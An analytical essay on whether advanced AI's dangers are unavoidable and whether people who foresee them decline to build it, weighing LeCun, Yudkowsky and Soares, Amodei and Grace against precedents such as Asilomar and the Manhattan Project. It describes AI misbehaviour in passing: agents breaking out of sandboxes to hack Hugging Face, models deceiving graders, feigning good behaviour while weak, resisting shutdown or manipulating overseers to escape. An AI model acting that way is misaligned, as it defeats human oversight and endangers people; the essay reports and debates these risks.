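# Are the dangers of advanced AI unavoidable, and do the people who see them refrain from building it?

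## The argument and its parts

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their founders, leaders and staff say that the technology they are working towards could kill everyone. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote the line in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and added that his company was trying its best, as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. In *Claude's Constitution*,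 its description of the character it wants its models to have, Anthropic calls its own position "peculiar" because it develops a technology that it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history.

The puzzle rests on the common-sense idea that people who expect a machine to kill them do not build it. The full argument has four premises. People have used versions of it to conclude that nobody will ever build the dangerous system, and also that the wrong people are building it now.

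### What the developers are building

The leading systems of late 2026 are reasoning language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and then learn, through further training, to work through problems in steps. In an essay quoted at length in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that they operate computers, collaborate with people and each other, and carry out research projects. Developers also use them to make the next generation of models, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this is starting to happen across the industry.

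Superintelligence would be an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns against building it, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field is aiming for it. Pachocki writes, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, that an AI system does not have to match every human ability to become very dangerous, only to surpass enough of them. So a system could be dangerous well before people agreed to call it superintelligent, which matters for anyone who plans to stop in time.

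Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is hard partly because developers don't write out a language model's inner workings. They use a training program that repeats a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and they only partly understand the resulting system. In The Tribune's *'No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise'*, Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". He also believes that no company has solved alignment well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate*.

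### The four premises

The argument runs like this:

1. The danger is extreme. Superintelligence could kill everyone, or do harm on a comparable scale.
2. The danger is unavoidable. It follows if anyone builds the system, whatever care the builder takes.
3. Anyone competent to build the system will see how dangerous it is (the recognition claim).
4. Anyone who sees the danger will not build (the restraint claim).

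Many people accept that the danger is extreme without accepting the rest of the argument. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* want the world to treat "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Mitigation only makes sense if somebody can reduce the risk, so a signatory who means the sentence literally rejects the second premise.

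Even the people who call the danger unavoidable attach a condition. Scher told TVW that superintelligence would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built it "with our current methods and our current understanding". Yudkowsky and Soares say in If Anyone Builds It that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy. Their claim is about anyone who builds it with roughly today's knowledge, which is the most sensible reading of the premise. This is still a strong claim, because it means that no frontier developer, however conscientious, can now make the project safe by working more carefully.

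The recognition claim depends on what "competent" covers. In bridge-building, an engineer uses largely the same knowledge to put up a bridge and to tell whether it will stand. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, argues that AI is different. He said in October 2026 that people assume whoever built a system understands it, and that this assumption fails with AI, as NDTV reported in *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. If Turner is right, a team can be very good at producing capable models but poor at foreseeing what they will do, so it may be competent at building them without recognizing the danger. The argument also requires "see" to mean "believe", since a developer may have heard every case for the danger and found none of them convincing.

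At least one AI builder defends the restraint claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He accepts that an unavoidable danger would call for restraint but denies that this danger is unavoidable. This position is consistent, whether or not Anthropic would in fact stop. His case also shows why the argument needs its second premise. Someone who thinks a danger is extreme but manageable may take that as a reason to build carefully, and the restraint claim, properly stated, allows this.

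### Two opposite conclusions

Together, the recognition claim and the restraint claim imply that anyone competent to build superintelligence will not build it. This is logically equivalent to saying that whoever builds it is not competent. Which version sounds natural depends on a person's other beliefs.

Suppose that incompetent people cannot build superintelligence. This is plausible on its face, since it would be one of the hardest engineering feats ever attempted. The reassuring conclusion is then that nobody builds it, because competent people decline to and incompetent people fail.

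Suppose instead that someone is building advanced AI and making progress. Then the builders must be people who failed to see the danger. This conclusion is more alarming than the observation that AI is dangerous, because it means that the people with the worst judgement are the ones left to build it.

The two conclusions share most of their premises and cannot both be true. The recognition claim, the restraint claim and the assumption that the incompetent will fail together imply that no superintelligence will appear, so if one does, at least one of them is false. The alarming conclusion replaces the assumption about the incompetent with the claim that people can build a superintelligence without understanding it.

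The existence of OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't quite refute the reassuring conclusion. Neither company has built superintelligence, and a defender can reply that they will stop once they are close enough to see the danger for themselves. That reply depends heavily on their noticing in time. In the essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki says it is becoming harder to tell exactly how capable an AI system is, which would make it harder to stop just short of a threshold.

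The alarming conclusion is also hard to reconcile with how Altman and Hubinger talk, since both warn about the danger. Someone who wants to keep the conclusion must say that they don't believe their own warnings, or don't believe them deeply enough to act on them. Otherwise the restraint claim is false, and some people who see the danger build advanced AI anyway.

Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks that talk of extinction is mostly good business. It brings publicity, persuades investors that the technology is powerful, and encourages regulators to block free competing models, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). On his account there is no puzzle, because the danger is not extreme and the companies have other reasons to say that it is. This may well explain some of what companies say, but it doesn't explain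 as well why Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and, as Tom's Hardware reported, accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

### Two senses of "unavoidable"

People use the word "unavoidable" for two different claims. Unavoidable danger is the claim in the second premise, that disaster follows if anyone builds the system. Inevitable development is the claim that someone will build the system whatever any one developer does. A person can hold either claim without the other. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the coming period "both turbulent and inevitable", yet he thinks good choices can make the risks very small. Yudkowsky and Soares think that disaster follows from building, but in *If Anyone Builds It* they fault developers for not even raising the idea of an international treaty to prevent it, which suggests they don't think development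 is inevitable. The technology critic Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects inevitability altogether, arguing that regulation shapes which uses of a technology make money.

The two claims pull in opposite directions on the question of whether to build, and a little arithmetic makes this plain. Let *d* be the chance of disaster if anyone builds the system, and *q* the chance that someone else builds it if one particular developer stays out. If that developer builds, the chance of disaster is *d*. If it stays out, the chance is *q* × *d*. Staying out therefore lowers the risk by

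*d* × (1 − *q*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is 90%. If nobody else would build, staying out removes all 90 percentage points of risk, which is a very strong reason to refrain. If the probability that someone else would build, *q*, is 95%, staying out removes only 4.5 points. If *q* is 100%, the danger remains at 90% and a single developer cannot reduce it by staying out.

Katja Grace makes the same point in words in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). If others will take the risk anyway, taking it oneself adds less danger, so people who would never have deployed a dangerous system if the decision were theirs alone now have a reason to deploy it. Elon Musk explained his own change of mind in much the same way, in a remark quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*: "it's happening whether I do it or not". This reasoning is somewhat circular,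 because if enough developers build AI in the belief that its development is inevitable, they make it inevitable.

However, the inevitability of development can by itself only reduce the safety case for staying out to zero. It cannot create a safety case for building unless the developer's care makes a difference. Suppose a careful developer's system has a lower chance of disaster, *c*, and building it first prevents careless developers from building at all. Building then lowers the overall risk whenever *c* is smaller than *q* × *d*. If *d* is 30% and *q* is 90%, staying out leaves a risk of 27%, so a developer who could get its own risk down to 10% would lower the overall risk by building. But if the danger is unavoidable, care changes nothing, so *c* equals *d* and can never be smaller than *q* × *d*.

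Anthropic defends its existence with this kind of reasoning. It calls its work a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. The bet makes sense only if development is close to inevitable and the danger is avoidable. Someone who thinks the danger is unavoidable should reject the bet, even if they accept that others will build powerful AI. The reasoning is also generous to Anthropic, because a careful developer may fail to keep careless ones out and may speed them up by competing with them.

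### What a stated probability of catastrophe is

Much of the evidence about who sees the danger consists of stated probabilities of catastrophe, often called p(doom). Each is a person's own guess at the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, since there are no past cases to compute it from. Yudkowsky and Soares think most such figures are too low, but in If Anyone Builds It they still describe them as "just researchers' guesses". They contrast these guesses with the work of structural engineers, who use measurements and generally aim to keep the chance of serious failure over fifty years below 1 in 100,000. They add, fairly, that the roughness of the guesses is no comfort, because a rough guess can be too optimistic as easily as too pessimistic.

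The figures also measure different things. Hubinger's is the chance that all humans die within ten years. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, which If Anyone Builds It quotes, is the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", with no time limit. Turner put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three and then said, according to NDTV, "It depends on what we do next." His number therefore includes a forecast of what governments and companies will do. It would be a mistake to use these percentages to rank how worried each person is.

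The main problem for this argument is that an overall probability of disaster combines the chance that anyone builds the dangerous system with the chance of disaster if someone does. Two people can therefore both say 10% and disagree about whether the danger is unavoidable. One may be sure that superintelligence is coming and think it will probably go well, while the other may be sure that it would kill everyone but think it very unlikely that anyone will manage to build it. Amodei makes his meaning clear by describing the remaining 75 to 90 percent as the chance that people develop the technology and everything goes fine. He thinks the danger is extreme but not unavoidable.

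### Four positions

People who take up these questions mostly end up in one of four places, depending on which premises they keep.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that nobody will build something they know is unsafe. "You just don't build it," he said in Paris in 2023 (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the danger is unavoidable with anything like present knowledge. They write in *If Anyone Builds It* that the people who understood the danger "simply didn't start AI companies".

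Amodei holds that careful developers can manage the danger, because its size depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

Grace, writing for AI Impacts, argues that knowing the danger will not reliably stop people from building advanced AI, because whoever takes the risk gets the benefits, while most of the harm from extinction would fall on everyone else.

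## The view that nobody will build what they know to be unsafe

In Paris in June 2023, LeCun said, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He gave his reasons in an interview with Griffiths (2023) before taking part in a public debate in Toronto the following week on whether AI threatens humanity's existence.

### LeCun's case

LeCun starts from the claim that people will have to build human-level AI on purpose, making choices throughout, and that it will not "just emerge". He expects them to begin with systems that have the same kinds of abilities as humans but are much less intelligent. They will run these systems in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it, and will be able to switch them off. Then they will make them smarter a little at a time. He says it is science fiction to think that someone will turn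 on a machine one day and find that it is superintelligent.

LeCun thinks engineers will work out how to make advanced AI safe as they work out how to build it. In 1930 nobody could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one. Engineers later put a lot of effort into making turbojets reliable, and people now fly without worrying about them. LeCun also expects advanced AI to have no wish to dominate anyone. He thinks humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, and points out that orangutans, which are intelligent, don't have it.

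LeCun told Griffiths he was "pretty confident" that someone would find a way to make advanced AI safe, so he rejects the premise that the danger is unavoidable. If nobody finds a way, he thinks developers will stop building it, because customers won't want dangerous machines and so only people with bad intentions would have a reason to make them.

LeCun offers two precedents for giving up a promising technology: nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan from the 1950s for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. Orion is a poor example of builders restraining themselves, because its designers, who included the physicist Freeman Dyson, wanted to carry on. Governments and funders ended the project in 1965, after the 1963 test ban treaty had outlawed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space and NASA and the US Air Force had lost interest in paying for it. Yet in Paris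 LeCun argued against government regulation that would stall AI's development and said it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key", according to Taylor.

The turbojet analogy has a similar weakness, because people built and flew turbojets long before they became very safe. The engines of Germany's wartime jet fighter, the Messerschmitt 262, often lasted no more than 25 hours. In January 1954, a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, made changes without having found the cause, and resumed flights in March. In April another Comet broke up, killing 21. Investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue in the cabin only after this second crash. The history of jets therefore supports LeCun's claim that engineers can eventually make a dangerous machine safe, but it counts against his claim that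 people don't build the machine until they have.

Others have made the related argument that it is too early to work on safety, like designing airbags before anybody had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that AI systems already act in the world, so safety researchers have something to work on now. Their survey sets out to rebut the sceptics and isn't a neutral guide to them, but this reply seems right. LeCun's conduct supports it, since he told Griffiths that he had thought a great deal about how to design AI for safety and had a possible solution, but that nobody had built it, so "we don't know if it works".

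### What he says in 2026

LeCun has since founded AMI Labs, a company that works on a different kind of AI. He is still not worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity, Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In Seoul in October 2026, he strengthened his jet comparison, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that AI advances gradually and in many separate fields, so no system could suddenly appear and take over, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

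Much of this confidence comes from his low opinion of large language models, the systems that the frontier developers build. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that in a lecture in Paris in September he said they were very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. In Seoul he said that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception is awkward for him because writing software is a large part of making the next generation of AI.

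He also thinks these models are badly designed. In 2023 he called them "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years. In a talk he gave while still at Meta, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said AI should be safe by design rather than through later adjustment. Brown University (2026) quotes him as saying that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". His position is consistent if he means that the design is unsafe but the systems are too weak for this to be catastrophic. Still, the leading companies, which don't share his opinion of the design, have spent years building something LeCun considers unsafe in principle. His maxim therefore implies only that people won't build what they themselves believe to be unsafe, which is much less reassuring than the claim that nobody will build what *is*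 unsafe.

LeCun's account of the Hugging Face incident raises the same difficulty. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, that "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He may well be right about the cause, but sandboxes were the precaution he was counting on in 2023, and a leading developer failed to build good ones. He also said that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, yet his argument relies on such companies to notice when a system is unsafe and stop.

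### Pinker's version

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, gives a shorter argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The disaster stories, he writes, assume that people are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI and yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing how it works. He thinks real engineers develop a technology in steps, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety. He borrows a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who does worry about AI, that civil engineers just talk about building bridges, not about building bridges that don't fall down.

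LeCun used much the same argument against Russell in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and it can make the coffee more certain by disabling that person, then doing so best serves its goal, even if it has no wish to dominate. LeCun answered that it would take extraordinary stupidity to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Both agreed that a careless design would be dangerous, but they disagreed about how reliably designers would see the flaw and correct it.

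Pinker's contrast between the gifted and the foolish also treats the builder as one person. In an organisation, the people who understand a hazard may not be the people who decide whether to go ahead. The space shuttle programme had many talented people. On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke up the next day, and its seven astronauts died.

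Things can also go wrong when nobody skips the tests. In Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'*, Erez Firt of the University of Haifa answers LeCun that people have always meant to build safely and have still failed. He cites Chernobyl, submarines that sank and baby formula that killed infants. Chernobyl is a particularly good example because the reactor exploded during a safety test. Firt adds that an intelligent system might escape a test environment by manipulating the people overseeing it, a problem that bridges and jet engines don't pose.

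Pinker has also applied the restraint claim to Elon Musk. On a podcast in 2018, he said Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he were serious about the AI threat (Fortune, 2018). Musk replied that a car's software is narrow AI, made for one job, and that his warnings were about general AI. That was a fair answer at the time, but in 2023 Musk founded xAI, which builds general AI. Either he wasn't serious about the threat or the restraint claim is wrong about him.

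### What has to be true for builders to stop

LeCun's fallback works only if the danger becomes apparent while there is still time to stop, the people deciding would bear enough of the harm to care about it, and everyone capable of building the system decides to stop.

Gradual progress makes people more likely to notice the danger in time, which is why LeCun insists on it, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. On 1 March 1954, American weapons designers, who were among the best physicists in the world, tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had years of experience with smaller bombs, and they made the error in a part of the physics they thought they understood.

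The people who see a warning also have to believe it. LeCun attributes the Hugging Face incident to a badly built sandbox, but someone who expects AI to escape human control can see it as an early case of that happening. If developers can always blame an accident on a fault they know how to fix, even a series of accidents may never give them a reason to stop.

LeCun relies on customers to deter developers from building dangerous machines, which he says customers won't want. This works when the danger falls on the buyer and the buyer can see it, but much less well when the harm falls on other people. Leaded petrol poisoned the public, and companies went on selling it in the United States for decades after lead killed workers at a New Jersey refinery in 1924. Extinction would kill the developers too, but Grace's point still applies, since they would bear only a small part of the harm.

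Even someone who bears the whole risk may accept it. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, helped develop rocket-powered cars in the late 1920s and then worked on liquid-fuel rockets. He must have known that rocket engines were dangerous. On 17 May 1930, one exploded on his test bench in Berlin and a fragment killed him. His assistant Arthur Rudolph went on to build a safer version of the engine, and much later managed the development of the Saturn V, the rocket that took people to the Moon. LeCun could fairly cite Rudolph's work in support of his view, since engineers did learn from the accident, but they could do so because it killed only Valier.

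Of the conditions this view depends on, the hardest to meet is probably that every developer must stop. Suppose ten developers each have a 95% chance of recognising a real danger and stopping, and each decides independently. The chance that all ten stop is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With twenty developers, it is about 36%. Real developers read the same research and can warn each other, so their decisions would be linked and the odds might be better. But developers who rely on the same evidence can also make the same mistake, and competition gives each of them a reason to discount bad news.

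Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who argued against LeCun in Toronto, thinks the field has already failed a small version of this test. Researchers had advised for years against connecting powerful AI systems to the internet or teaching them to write code or manipulate people. By 2023, he told Griffiths, companies had done all of these, because "commercial pressures have just thrown all our wisdom out the window". LeCun could reply that these systems weren't yet powerful enough for the advice to matter. That is a reasonable defence, but developers can repeat it each time their systems become more capable.

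### Where scientists held back

Biologists have twice done roughly what LeCun predicts. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to ones that live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. By 1973 other researchers had found much easier ways to join DNA from different species, so the question now concerned other laboratories too.

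In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Berg later wrote that all scientists observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. They kept a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the risks came to look smaller than many had feared.

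The moratorium was real restraint by scientists who wanted to do the work, and it began before anyone had come to harm. But it lasted only about seven months, and the scientists expected to resume most of their experiments. Their discipline weakened a little once the commercial value of the work became clear. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA before the authorities had certified it.

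The newer case is mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might get past the immune defences of humans, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could keep it in check. They thought making one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them were giving up their own goal, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who stopped working towards a mirror cell.

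The mirror-life case comes closer than Asilomar to what LeCun has in mind, since the scientists concluded that such organisms were too dangerous to make, rather than asking for a pause while they wrote the rules. However, they gave up rather little. Most of the expected medical benefits come from individual mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell, and the scientists wanted that research to continue. It is also too early to say whether their restraint will last once the work becomes easy.

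### Where they went ahead

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, counts as two cases because its scientists faced two dangers. One was that the bomb might destroy the world by accident. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air's nitrogen. Hans Bethe worked through the physics and found this extremely unlikely. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said in an interview published in 1959 that they would have stopped if the calculated chance had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied that the calculation ever gave such a figure.

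In a fuller report, Teller and two colleagues compared the energy the reaction would release with the energy it would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were always larger, so the fire would die out. The report is dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They also wrote that more work on the question was highly desirable.

This could lend some support to LeCun's view. The scientists noticed a possible catastrophe, checked it and, if Compton is right, had a limit on the risk they would accept. But a handful of people made that decision in secret for everyone else.

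The other danger was intended. Everyone at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, knew it could destroy a city. Many had joined because they feared Germany would build one first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, asked to leave and was gone by the end of the year. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

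In 1985, Rotblat wrote that the reason his colleagues most often gave him for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The project carried on after the original reason for building the bomb had disappeared, which counts against expecting developers to stop when the facts change.

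The scientists in the bird flu experiments paused at first and then went ahead. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever spread from person to person. Fouchier told *Science* that his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

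In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. Meanwhile the board looked at revised papers and changed its mind, voting 12 to 6 in Fouchier's case. Both papers appeared in full by June. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013. The US government stopped funding such work in 2014 and lifted the ban in 2017, and by 2019 it had approved new funding for both laboratories.

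Fouchier and Kawaoka saw the danger, so the recognition claim holds in their case. But they argued for going ahead because nature might produce the same virus on its own, and knowing which mutations to look for could give the world an early warning. Their critics thought a laboratory accident was the greater risk. A scientist who accepts the argument for going ahead doesn't feel reckless, so LeCun's maxim gives him no reason to stop.

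### What separates the cases

| Case | Who could do it | The prize | Agreement on the danger | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Many laboratories, in a field where people knew each other | Large, but a pause only delayed it | Wide agreement that nobody knew the risk | Moderate: the work was cheap, but scientists wanted to publish it |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Nobody yet, and few laboratories close | Modest, and mostly available by safer means | Wide among the scientists who studied it | Fairly easy while the work remains slow and specialised |
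| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | One vast project and a feared rival | Victory in a world war | Agreement on the bomb's power, not on whether to build it | Hard in wartime |
| Bird flu, 2011–12 | Two leading laboratories | Scientific credit and possible early warning | Sharp disagreement | Hard until the scientists announced it |

Whether scientists hold back seems to depend less on how many of them there are than on what they stand to gain. Only two laboratories led the bird flu work, and they went ahead, while a much larger field observed the moratorium on recombinant DNA. Scientists held back when they could get most of what they wanted later or by another route, and the one clear breach in San Francisco came when a valuable product was within reach. Agreement also matters, particularly about what would make it safe to start again. Berg and his colleagues could write rules for containing bacteria,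 but the flu researchers and their critics never agreed on whether the experiments made a pandemic more or less likely.

Advanced AI has one advantage over most of these cases. Few companies can train the most capable models, and they need very large data centres, which are hard to hide. On the other points it looks more like the bomb and the bird flu work. The potential gains are enormous, nobody has shown another way to get all of them, and the experts disagree about the danger itself. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that LeCun has accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers" to get freely downloadable models outlawed and keep control for himself. Amodei's company denies ever seeking such a ban. If either man came to believe a particular system was too dangerous to build, it is hard to see what evidence would convince the other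 in time.

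## The view that the danger is unavoidable and those who saw it stayed out

LeCun expects engineers to learn how to make advanced AI safe while they build it, as they did with jets. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, think this cannot work for superintelligence because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. They make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and on the book's website. They also suggest that companies are trying to build superintelligence anyway because the people who understood the danger stayed out.

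### Why present methods would fail

The case starts from how developers make AI. A large language model consists of billions of numbers. In training, a program scores the model's output and nudges each number in the direction that would have improved the score, a procedure called gradient descent. Nobody chooses the individual numbers or can tell from them how the model will behave in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted" in the online *Resources for Chapter 2* of their book.

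Developers can therefore only reward behaviour, not install a goal directly, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model gives honest answers throughout its training. It may have acquired something like a preference for honesty, or for answers that graders approve of. As long as the graders can check the answers, both preferences earn the same score, so the training does not favour either. The difference appears later, when the model can give false answers that no grader will catch. "You don't get what you train for," the authors write in a passage that The Spectator quotes. They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food because sugar gave them energy, and their descendants invented sweeteners that provide almost no energy.

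A superintelligence with goals of its own could be deadly without hating anyone. Energy and raw materials help with almost any goal, and people would get in the way because they use the same resources and might switch the system off or build a rival. The authors say a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month, which would leave people very little time to react.

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on general AI since the 1990s and runs projects that aim to build it, disputes the claim that an AI with odd goals would certainly kill everyone. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, he concedes that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. But he argues that developers don't pick at random, because they start from human values and train the system to serve people. He adds that more intelligent animals tend to be more compassionate,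 which is a weak argument, since humans are the most intelligent species and have driven many others to extinction. His point about randomness is stronger, and it shifts the dispute to how large the range of acceptable goals is and how close training can get to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the range of good outcomes is tiny. They are therefore confident about the outcome while admitting that they can't predict the details, just as a person can be almost sure that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing which number will win. The comparison works only if good outcomes are as rare as winning tickets, and nobody has measured that. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no evidence could count against the case. They run an AI company, Mechanize, and their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.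 Their criticism is partly right, because the decisive observation would be how a superintelligence turned out, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would live to record it. That doesn't make Yudkowsky and Soares wrong, but near-certainty is hard to justify when all the available evidence is indirect, such as how well developers have controlled current models.

### Only one attempt

Most engineers can try again after a design fails. Suppose each of a team's designs has a one-in-five chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten designs works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the first failure would kill the team, its chance of success is only 20%. Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that humanity is in the position of the team with one attempt.

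He uses space probes to show that clever precautions don't remove the problem. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 lander so that they could send it new software by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they couldn't send a fix. Developers who plan to watch an AI system and retrain it when it misbehaves depend on a similar channel, and a system with goals of its own might have a reason to block it.

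Testing has limits too. NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992 at a cost of $813 million and lost it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapour had leaked slowly into the feed lines in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. The difference between test conditions and real ones is larger for AI developers, because they can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone. A system that weak has a reason to behave well whatever it would do with more power, just as someone who hopes to steal a billion dollars has a reason to repay a ten-dollar loan.

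Several researchers objected to an earlier version of this argument, and readers collected their replies in the discussion under *Irretrievability*. Paul Christiano, who used to work on alignment at OpenAI, expects developers to learn a lot by trial and error before the attempt that matters. Sam Marks, another safety researcher, thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to catch and study the problem. Yudkowsky answers that he never denied that people can learn from weaker systems. His example is France, which learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, but hadn't learned enough to stop the German invasion of 1940.

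That answer leaves open how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. One reader of the post pointed out that the historical examples can't settle this. Another noted that Germany also had only one attempt at its invasion, and succeeded. Yudkowsky's own main example is similarly mixed. The two Viking landers were NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and both landed safely. He would say, surely correctly, that NASA understood its probes far better than anyone understands a language model. But then disaster is likely because of the lack of understanding, and having a single attempt makes the disaster permanent and rules out the usual way of recovering from ignorance.

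### A claim about present methods

Yudkowsky limits his claim to superintelligence built "with anything remotely like modern methods and modern levels of understanding". In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, he says that none of the difficulties would be impossible for human science if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky writes that people lack the textbook from the future that contains the simple solutions to alignment. He gives an example from the history of neural networks, the kind of program that language models are. For decades most researchers built them with a complicated mathematical function, the sigmoid, which passed training signals badly through many layers. Eventually researchers found that a very simple rule, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero, worked much better. Yudkowsky expects alignment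 to have solutions that are just as simple, but he expects developers to attempt superintelligence before they find them.

The claim depends on present knowledge, so it allows for a way out. According to MIRI (2024), both men think people should stop trying to align superintelligence at humanity's current level of intelligence. People should first make themselves smarter, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave the problem to those smarter people. That plan is ambitious in its own right and would mean a very long delay, but not a permanent ban. Goertzel accuses them of "treating beneficial AGI [artificial general intelligence] as impossible", but a reader commenting on his essay rightly corrected him by quoting the book, which limits its claim to current technologies.

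The claim is limited to methods "remotely like" present ones, and that limit is vague. If researchers found a reliable way to read a model's goals from its numbers, developers could still train it by gradient descent but would understand it far better. A critic and a defender could disagree about whether such methods were still "remotely like" present ones, and so about whether the claim still applied.

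### Is control impossible in principle?

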